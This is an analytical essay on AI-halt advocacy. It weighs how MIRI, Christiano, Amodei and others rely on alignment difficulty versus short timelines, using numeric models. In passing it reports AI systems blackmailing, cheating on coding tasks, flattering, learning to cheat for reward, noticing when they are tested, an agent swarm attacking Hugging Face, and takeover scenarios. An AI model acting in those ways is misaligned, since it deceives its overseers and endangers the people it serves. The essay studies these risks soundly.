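In 2022 the LessWrong commenter who wanted many more people to work on alignment asked whether Yudkowsky expected this to fail because he was sure that AI would come soon, or because he thought that 5,000 people working for about 15 years would still have less than a 10% chance of meaningful progress. Bensinger replied that the second sounded more like Yudkowsky. He also quoted Yudkowsky as calling it mentally harmful to name particular years, though Yudkowsky conceded that he seemed to act like someone whose median date for AGI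 was "well before 2050".

This is a colleague's guess, but Yudkowsky's later work is consistent with it. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little of their 2025 book on how quickly AGI may appear. Their central claim is about what happens if anyone builds superintelligence, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 can fully accept it. One reader on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside questions of timing as too hard, so the only specific assumption behind their recommendations is that alignment is very hard.

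The two-date model gives a rough estimate of how fifty years would affect MIRI's case. Yudkowsky's article in TIME suggests a median of at least thirty years for alignment. Two generations would be fifty years and four would be a hundred. The poll's median date for AGI is 2032, about six years from now. The table also includes a median of five years for alignment, for comparison with the view that it is much easier.

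| Median time to solve alignment | Chance of success, AI in 6 years | Chance of success, AI in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 57% | 99% |
| 30 years | 5% | 70% |
| 50 years | 2% | 50% |
| 100 years | 0.2% | 24% |

For someone who believes that solving alignment will take multiple generations, learning that AI was fifty years away would be very good news, but still not good enough. If their median estimate for solving alignment were also fifty years, humanity would have an even chance of failing, which MIRI thinks would mean extinction. Researchers would need another 130 years to reach a 90% chance of success. For someone whose median estimate was five years, having fifty would almost defeat the argument that alignment cannot be solved in time.

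MIRI would lose the case for starting now, because in the model the halt could wait until year 49 and people would enjoy better AI in the meantime. MIRI's warning that economies will become entangled with AI is a reason to halt somewhat earlier than that. MIRI could also reply, correctly, that nobody will ever know that AI is fifty years away, but that changes the example, which assumes people do know.

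The case for the off switch would remain much stronger than the case for the ban. MIRI uses this term for the systems governments would need to shut down frontier AI projects quickly: a register of the relevant companies and hardware, a limited number of monitored sites for advanced AI work, and a chain of command for the decision. It points out that governments could also use the off switch in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic. MIRI calls building it the world's top immediate priority, though a government with fifty years to spare would not need to hurry.

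The difficulty itself might also change over fifty years. MIRI is pessimistic about AI built with something like today's methods, but expects that better methods exist in principle. Fifty years ago hardly anyone was training neural networks. If researchers abandoned them for something they could understand line by line, "multiple generations" might turn out to be far too long an estimate. They might equally move to something worse. Difficulty and timing are therefore not really independent over half a century, though it is still useful to vary one while holding the other fixed.

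A few people hold the combination of views described in the test. One is the LessWrong commenter who wished that a more prominent advocate with long timelines would endorse the book's thesis. The commenter was replying to a warning about false alarms that Davis (2025) had given the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, and wrote that a few others also state long timelines publicly.

The commenter gave no date, and "long" has no fixed meaning in this field. For comparison, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in roughly the next ten to fifteen years, another 40–45% over roughly the following 45 years, and a median of about 2075. Someone who accepts that forecast and thinks alignment needs two generations should expect about a 50% chance that AGI comes first. They have good reason to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, but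 much less reason to want a halt this year.

If alignment takes fifty years or more, nearly all forecasts have AGI arriving too soon. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers imply about a 60% chance that its demanding version of AGI exists by 2065, which is 39 years away. This is why arguments about dates do so little to change MIRI's position. But estimates of the difficulty range from "we already have the basic ideas" to "never", and if the most optimistic are right, MIRI's demand loses most of its support.

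### What would end the halt

MIRI has described the conditions for ending a halt several times but has never given a date. In *The Problem* it asks for much the same scientific consensus as Bourgon's Senate statement, and wants the halt to last until people can make superintelligence "alignable". In the strategy update it keeps Bourgon's security condition and adds that humanity's knowledge, and its "justified confidence" in that knowledge, must have changed drastically. In 2025 MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that creating it later might be acceptable.

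News that AI was fifty years away would meet none of these conditions, while a convincing solution to alignment would meet most of them. But the conditions don't prove that MIRI relies on difficulty, because Ruth could accept them too. She wants a halt because AI is so close, but she would also want researchers to finish their work on alignment before anyone lifted it. We can learn from an exit condition what an advocate hopes a halt will achieve, but much less about why they think it has to begin now.

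MIRI's conditions for ending the halt depend on experts agreeing that a solution works, but MIRI doesn't trust the present experts to know. If a crash programme would fill up with people who exaggerate their own proposals, the committee that decides whether the halt can end might too. Scientists could reach a consensus on a solution that turns out to be lethal. "Justified confidence" is a stricter standard than consensus, but somebody still has to decide whether the confidence is justified. MIRI concedes that regulators may find it difficult to tell when it is safe to proceed.

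This is one reason some people at MIRI look to enhanced human researchers. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so it needs some way to end the halt eventually. Soares has suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on human cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software). MIRI thinks these approaches would be far less risky and that officials could judge their success more easily. A psychologist can test whether a treatment has improved someone's reasoning, but no such test exists for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

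Enhancement might be slow, however. One commenter on the strategy update thought repeated embryo selection would take decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already know enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though probably much less in an adult. Even if that is right and doctors could do it safely next year, the children would not turn 25 and start work on alignment until the early 2050s, so a halt that relied on them as its main researchers would have to last at least 25 years.

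Brain emulation could produce each researcher faster, since software doesn't need to grow up, but nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail. Several commenters also disliked the idea. One pointed out that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the person running on it. Another argued that an emulation with thousands of years of experience and an upgraded brain would be another hazardous superintelligence. MIRI's hope that enhancement is much safer therefore depends on keeping the enhancement modest, at least until the new researchers have done some of the work.

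### Is alignment really that hard?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to MIRI's plan for enhanced humans by arguing that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They think current AI already misbehaves in fairly human ways. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that AI systems acquire alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider all of these rare and recognisably human.

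They are right that a taste for flattery isn't very alien. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI needn't be alien to be dangerous. People have conflicting and often selfish preferences, and a single human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too. That reply supports the claim that AI is dangerous but weakens MIRI's position, because it applies to enhanced humans as well. The essay also appeared before this year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, which make "rare" less reassuring, although hacking is fairly human behavior.

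Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since developers trained the systems until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She could be generous or planning to poison everybody, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

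The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI, because nobody has adjusted the colleague's brain millions of times until she looked generous, and people know a great deal about what other humans are like. Another reply to the essay was that some of the worst behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so a sound argument that it will appear deserves attention before anyone has observed it. That reply is reasonable as a defence of a warning, but less satisfactory as a defence of the claim that alignment will take generations. That claim estimates a length of time, and MIRI supports it mainly with its own experience and the field's lack of progress.

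The complaint also bears on the exit condition. If researchers can learn almost nothing from good behaviour in weak systems, that will still be true thirty years into a halt, and scientists would have to reach their consensus largely through theory. MIRI should therefore be able to say what a convincing theory would look like, or at least which experimental results would make it more hopeful. The claim that alignment takes fifty years would be easier to trust if MIRI did so.

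Much of the theoretical dispute is about evolution. Natural selection in effect "trained" humans to have children, but humans ended up wanting ice cream and inventing contraception, so MIRI expects training to give AI similarly unpredictable goals. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, and write that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too.

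The point about the genome is strong and makes the analogy with evolution much weaker evidence than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. MIRI accepts that training is far less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions first and then build on them. The usury example is less helpful to the critics. Medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, and its bankers understood the rule well enough to know what they had to disguise, so they hid the interest in exchange rates.

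Kraus has similar doubts about the book's other analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, to nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than people can react, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one gap. They also list ways in which superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons descend from explosives made to kill people, while AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Such comparisons make it plausible that alignment is hard, but they don't help anyone estimate whether solving it would take ten years or a hundred.

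Both critiques also question the sharp line between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to correct. Barnett and colleagues place Microsoft in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI to spend some time in that middle region, where people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help wipe out humanity and some of whom would alert the press. Kraus is more careful. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and says that such a jump is far from certain. Without it, step-by-step alignment work could remain useful for much longer.

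Another criticism accepts that alignment needs deep new ideas but denies that these must take generations. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought that researchers might solve the problem within ten years, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed their own line of attack and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and anyone judging their progress in 1904 would have been very pessimistic. MIRI's defender agreed with most of this, or was at least sympathetic to it, although MIRI could easily see the work taking generations. Another participant, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, recalled that it used to be overconfident about solving alignment quickly and suspected that it was now overconfident in the opposite direction.

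Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who took part in the conversation Davis published, thinks the pessimism is selective. She complained that Yudkowsky and Soares reject one technical approach after another as false hope, then become hopeful about politics. The strategy update is less open to this charge than the book may be, because in the update MIRI says that its policy work seems "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knows of seems worse. This position is consistent, but a reader who is less certain about the difficulty of alignment will rank the plans differently.

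Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, agrees in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) that AI won't stop at the human level and that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. He also strongly supports MIRI's proposed off switch. He disagrees with MIRI most about how hard alignment is. He is cautiously optimistic that building superintelligence without a catastrophe is no harder than the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which took about three and eight years respectively.

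Two ideas account for about half of McCluskey's optimism. One is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it. Yudkowsky thinks this conflicts with pursuing any goal effectively. McCluskey blames the conflict on attempts to add corrigibility to an AI that already has other goals, and prefers a proposal by Max Harms in which corrigibility is the only goal. A roughly corrigible AI would then help people make it more corrigible, which leaves more room for error on the first try. McCluskey finds it hard to see what researchers would learn about corrigibility in another decade that they couldn't discover sooner. The other idea comes from Eric Drexler, who proposed building AI as a collection of tools with short-term tasks instead of a single agent with long-term aims.

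Given that view of the difficulty, he asks for much less. He wants policy experts to prepare to slow or halt some AI development for several years. The restrictions would apply mainly to work on autonomous agents and would exempt Drexler's kind of tools. He would also require companies to regularly ask their best AI how risky it would be to build the next one. A long halt seems dangerous to him because developers might continue in secret without safety rules, and might work faster and less carefully once legal development resumed. He would rather wait for more evidence, since he is 85% confident that before any AI can conquer the world, some AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons.

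McCluskey also expects AI to improve less suddenly than MIRI does, so difficulty isn't their only disagreement. Still, comparing them is about as close as this debate comes to testing how the estimate of difficulty affects policy. He shares MIRI's fear of misaligned superintelligence and its first policy request, but he estimates the difficulty differently and favors a partial halt of several years instead of a worldwide ban that might last for generations.

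Several years may not be enough even on McCluskey's optimistic view, since with AI three years away the two-date model called for a fifteen-year halt even when the median was only five years. He would presumably reply that corrigibility and the tool-like systems make failure less likely to be fatal. But he admits that none of his options are as safe as he would like, and that he worries a good deal about how widely experts disagree on the difficulty of alignment.

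## Advocates who rely mainly on speed

The best-known people who called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 objected to the pace of AI development. They think a few more years could make a large difference, and that the leading companies may build dangerous systems before then. None of them based the call on the claim that alignment needs generations of research.

Christiano made the fullest case in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and the American president would have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and even if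 nobody did, people would no longer govern themselves.

A takeover requires both a system that can overpower humanity and a failure to align it, so this forecast combines timing with difficulty. Christiano has given enough numbers to roughly separate the two. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of a takeover on the fastest and easiest route at about one in two. Multiplying these gives about 17% for the coming year, which fits Christiano's remark, quoted by Zvi, that the one-year risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%.

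Christiano says that any such number is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model and no comparable events to count. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he called the one-year risk more like 10% than 1%. This may be a smaller change than it seems, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. The chance he gives to AI research speeding itself up in a sustained way changed more clearly, rising from a half to about two-thirds in two months.

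One reason for his alarm is a test of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. A year ago AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and Infobae quotes him as saying they now manage about 40%. He also said that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than people had seen in the previous decade. In his second lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention.

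The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of this argument. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a researcher may need a large training run to find out whether a new training method works, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that run. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic, which is some evidence that the comparison holds, but that part of its analysis isn't public.

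### What has changed since 2022

Christiano is pessimistic about the difficulty but not hopeless. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. Developers reward models for high scores, and some models learn to cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He expects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He puts the chance that his Alignment Research Center succeeds closer to 10% than to 50%. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

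Several approaches that are each unlikely to work can still give a reasonable chance that at least one does. If three approaches each had an independent 30% chance of working, at least one would work about two times in three. Their chances probably wouldn't be independent, because many approaches rely on people being able to judge what an AI has done. Somebody would also have to know which approach had worked.

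In June 2022 Christiano published a reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems might come soon, and that developers had to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expected researchers to learn a great deal before that try from experiments on weaker systems, and accused Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything useful beforehand. He also expected AI to become gradually better at improving itself, and to help with alignment along the way.

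That December he debated Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. In their published summary, Alfour bases his pessimism on a race between developers, on alignment being hard in ways that people handle badly, and on having little time to get better at it. The last two reasons are the difficulty and timing premises.

Christiano's dates were much later in 2023, when he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, called these "relatively modest timelines". Even if the definitions differ, going from 15% in seven years to 33% in one is a large change. Christiano now says he was most obviously wrong about the speed of AI, which moved much faster than he anticipated. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described the same world in 2016.

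So Christiano has mainly changed his mind about the timing premise. But the new dates also undermine his old reasons for optimism. He had counted on a gradual series of stronger systems, each of which would teach researchers something about the next. If ten years of progress happen in one, which he considers possible, researchers get one year to learn what he had expected them to learn in ten. Thinking that nobody will have time to do enough experiments on weak systems is reason enough for him to be less optimistic, even if he doesn't agree with Yudkowsky that such experiments teach little.

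### What he asks for

Christiano says developers should probably slow down now and may need to stop altogether on the current trajectory. In the third lecture he also asks for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. His most specific request, as Patel reports it, is that the companies pause work on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw the system going wrong.

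The slowdown would last until security, governance and risk management were good enough for people to be able to slow down again later, when it matters most. This condition for ending it is much weaker than MIRI's, because it does not require alignment to be solved. Christiano wants to use the first slowdown to make a second one possible, which is a good reason to start before anyone knows how long the alignment work will take.

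Even this weaker condition could take a long time to meet. Protecting a model's weights from a hostile state seems impossible to Zvi once the model runs on several cloud companies' machines around the world. He thinks a company has at least some chance if it keeps the model to itself. If he is right, a pause that lasts until the weights are secure could go on for years, unless companies stopped offering their best models to the public or governments settled for weaker security.

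### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for less. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI now helps to build AI. The second is July's attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

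His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
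3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder makes it a condition that China not overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wants tighter chip controls.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He thinks today's models are worth studying, but that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment then, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

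He also writes that progress would still seem fast, but gaining a year or two may require a severe slowdown. Suppose dangerous systems are A years away at the present pace, and companies want to delay them by D years. They must then work at a fraction

s = A / (A + D)

of the present pace. If dangerous systems are one year away, a one-year gain means going at half speed and a two-year gain means going at a third. If they are three years away, three-quarters and three-fifths are enough. Undoing the whole 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic would gain about eleven months if dangerous systems were a year away. None of this is a halt, but a company that had promised its investors exponential growth would notice it.

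Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors by themselves.

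### Slowing down and shutting down

Newspapers often report that all these people want to "stop" or "slow" AI, as if the two were the same. "Pacing the Frontier", a late-July letter signed by more than 1,300 employees from every frontier AI company in the United States, asks the government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI development deliberately. It doesn't ask for a slowdown, and its signers may or may not want one yet.

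In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, find three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to automating AI research, that automating it would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They take the claims seriously but recommend only preparations that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be exaggerated.

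Hinton, the Nobel laureate the lectures are named after, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to the news site Common Dreams. The warning is about timing and doesn't specify which law Congress should pass. It may also not be independent of Christiano's forecast, so the two shouldn't automatically be counted as separate expert estimates. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that he used to scare people by telling them AI might outsmart them within ten years, and that Christiano's talk of eighteen months terrified him. He planned to repeat it to the leaders of the European Union in Dublin that Friday.

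In October 2025, Hinton separately signed a public statement calling for a stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. His signature, unlike his remark about Congress, is evidence that he supports a ban.

Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded as alarmed as any of these advocates in November, when he wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that the next year will have great consequences. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not suggest that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI until federal safety regulations exist.

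| Who | What they want | Is it a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing automated AI development | No |
| Amodei | Slower progress, with evaluators inside the companies | No, and he opposes one |
| Christiano | A slowdown now, and a pause on algorithms until secrets are safe | Only for work on algorithms |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Yes |
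| MIRI | A worldwide ban until people can align superintelligence | Yes |

### If dangerous AI were twenty years away

Christiano's past views provide something close to a real test of what he would advocate if he expected powerful AI later. In 2023, when he expected very powerful AI much later than he does now, he led the push for responsible scaling policies, in which companies tie their precautions to what their models can do. But he also wrote that October that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it, which it wasn't. So he already saw some value in delay, and shorter timelines made him press for it. If dangerous AI were twenty years off and he knew it, companies would have time to secure their secrets and governments to build institutions, so his reasons for slowing down this year would mostly disappear.

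Amodei's case would disappear almost completely, because researchers would have today's models to study and at least ten times the extra time he hopes to gain. He would probably still want evaluators inside the companies, since agents that attack other people's computers are a problem at any date. The signers of the letter could still reasonably want the tools, but with little urgency. Hinton's one-year deadline would no longer apply, but he could still support a ban on superintelligence, because the conditions he signed up to don't include a date.

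Amodei's estimate of the difficulty of alignment determines whether he asks for a slowdown or a halt. If he came to think that alignment needed fifty years, an extra year or two would be almost worthless, and by his own promise he would have to consider stopping. Christiano might want to slow down even if alignment turned out to be easy. He thinks a lot would go wrong if superintelligence arrived within a year, and stolen weights would be dangerous even if the company that lost them could align its own systems.

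Christiano's coin flip also gives a rough estimate of how hard he thinks alignment is. In the two-date model, researchers have an even chance when the median time to solve alignment equals the time available, so if the fastest route leaves them two years, the implied median is two years. But some unaligned systems might never take over, in which case the coin flip is compatible with a harder problem. If three in every five failures ended in a takeover, the median would be a little over five years.

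A two-year pause helps most if alignment takes roughly two to five years. If the median estimate is thirty years, the pause adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment in time. Amodei's claim that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk therefore presupposes moderate difficulty. Someone with no idea whether alignment will take one year or a thousand can also support a short delay, but would expect a smaller benefit, about 7 points if dangerous AI is three years away.

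### Is a year or two far too little?

People who want a halt find Amodei's proposal too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the best safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if they couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. That is a good question because "infeasible and undesirable" covers two separate objections. If Amodei said yes, he and MIRI would disagree mainly about whether governments can enforce a pause. If he said no, they would also disagree about how hard alignment is, or about how much risk the benefits justify.

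If alignment could take generations, as MIRI estimates, an extra year or two would make little difference. MIRI also doubts that present experts could recognise a correct solution, which is a problem for Amodei because he wants outside evaluators to confirm that models are safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another year might produce better tests, but that wouldn't help if the company then made the same decision.

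Fithian proposes that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates with China to make the stop international. Someone who agrees with him could still support Amodei's first step, because governments that want to enforce a halt will need inspectors who know how the companies work, and embedded evaluators would give them some. But politicians may treat the evaluators as the solution and lose interest in anything stronger.

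### Those who want no slowdown

Other critics don't believe AI is moving towards danger this fast, or at all. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction was "not grounded on science", as Freedom Bunker reports. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger is the people who control the technology. Huang is right that nobody derived the 10% from a tested theory, but nobody has derived a figure close to zero from one either. Christiano admits that his own numbers also lack such a basis. Both critics spoke in a year when forecasters who expected fast progress found they had underestimated it.

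Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raises a more practical objection. He argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. This is a serious problem for a speed limit. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only place the acceleration between 1.5-fold and 2.8-fold. If the law required Anthropic to return to its old pace, inspectors couldn't say whether it had to slow down by a third or by nearly two-thirds. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would be easier to check, but it wouldn't cover the better algorithms that worry Christiano most.

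Governments mostly object to a slowdown because they might lose the AI race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. That reaction is hardly surprising, since the plan asks for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. The third step of the plan is also hard to achieve, because China has little reason to slow down as part of a plan designed to keep it behind.

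Companies have the same fear of one another. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This is a strong argument against expecting any company to slow down much alone, and Amodei tries to answer it with his second step. Christiano's worry about theft is a reason for those who fear rivals to slow down early. A lead is worth little if the rival can copy the finished system, so a country that wants to stay ahead should want its companies to secure their secrets before they build the system.

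The investor David Sacks has argued that product liability is a sufficient alternative. Amodei wants companies to be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but denies that this is enough. Liability works when the injured party can sue afterwards, which nobody could do after a takeover.

The ChinaTalk guests also discussed how much an eighteen-month pause would delay cancer cures. Amodei can't dismiss that delay, since he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Rodriguez notes that researchers could keep using existing models during a pause on new ones, and that they have barely begun to find out what the existing models can do. The pause would delay only the cures that need a better model, and nobody knows how many do.

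## Advocates who rely on uncertainty about both

Some people want a halt without believing that alignment needs generations of research or that superintelligence is three years away. They think nobody knows how long alignment will take or when superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody should build superintelligence until its developers can show that it is safe. The best-known expression of this view is the public statement that Hinton signed in October 2025.

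### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control.

The signatories are an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* adds Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

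These people could hardly have agreed on a forecast, and the statement contains none. An introductory paragraph mentions that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but that is the companies' goal, not the signers' prediction. The statement also contains no estimate of how hard alignment is, so signers might expect the research to take two years or never to finish.

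How much the prohibition would restrict depends on how far away superintelligence is and how hard alignment is. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the prohibition would restrict little for now, because nobody could break it yet. If alignment is easy, scientists should agree on a solution fairly soon, and only public approval would still be missing. Defenders of the statement have used the point about timing against critics who are sure that superintelligence is nowhere near, arguing that if those critics are right, the prohibition would barely affect anyone for years.

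That is a good reply to someone who objects to the wording, but enforcement is harder than it implies. Regulators can't wait until a superintelligence exists to forbid it, so they would have to set a limit somewhere below it, and companies might reach that limit long before they were close to anything dangerous. Deciding where to set the limit requires the kind of forecast that the signers avoided.

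### How modest premises multiply

Imagine an advocate called Nadia who finds both MIRI and Christiano too confident. The following numbers are only an illustration. She gives dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment will still be unsolved, and if alignment is unsolved, a 50% chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives within five years is then

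0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%.

| Change | Arrival within five years | Alignment unsolved by then | Catastrophe if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Arrival half as likely | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| Alignment half as likely to be unsolved | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Catastrophe half as likely | 20% | 80% | 25% | 4% |
| All three halved | 10% | 40% | 25% | 1% |

Halving any one of Nadia's three numbers halves the result, so her argument doesn't depend mainly on any single premise. If a critic shows that her number for the speed of AI is twice as high as it should be, she is still left with a 4% chance of catastrophe, which is far more than anyone accepts from a power station. Halving all three numbers cuts the risk from 8% to 1%. Moderate doubts about every premise can therefore weaken her case more than one strong objection.

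Nadia's argument doesn't depend on alignment being especially hard. In the two-date model, an 80% chance that five years won't be enough corresponds to a median of about twelve years for solving alignment, much less than MIRI's estimate of multiple generations. For that chance to be 40%, the median would have to be about four years.

Her 8% estimate would rise to 40% if she became certain that dangerous AI would arrive within five years, but only to 10% if she became certain that alignment would still be unsolved when it arrived. METR's November report should therefore worry her more than another failed alignment method would. The 8% also leaves out the risk from AI that arrives later. A further 30% chance that it arrives in about fifteen years would add 6 percentage points, assuming the same twelve-year median for solving alignment and the same 50% chance of catastrophe.

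Even people with firmer views sometimes argue as Nadia does. In his second Hinton lecture, Christiano said that catastrophe is plausible enough that people need to prepare for it, whether the chance is "50% or 5% or 90%". Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes this in support of research on reading the internal workings of AI models, which he considers worthwhile at any odds. He adds that the odds should still determine how much people spend. A prohibition costs much more than a research programme, so a 5% chance of catastrophe that justifies the research may not justify the prohibition.

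### Toby Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is the real person whose view comes closest to Nadia's. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines this as systems that could take over the world and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast, so his forecast is unusually close to a forecast of the arrival date itself. His 80% confidence interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If that leaves a 10% chance of arrival in under three years, a lognormal curve through that point and the median gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, the same as Nadia's.

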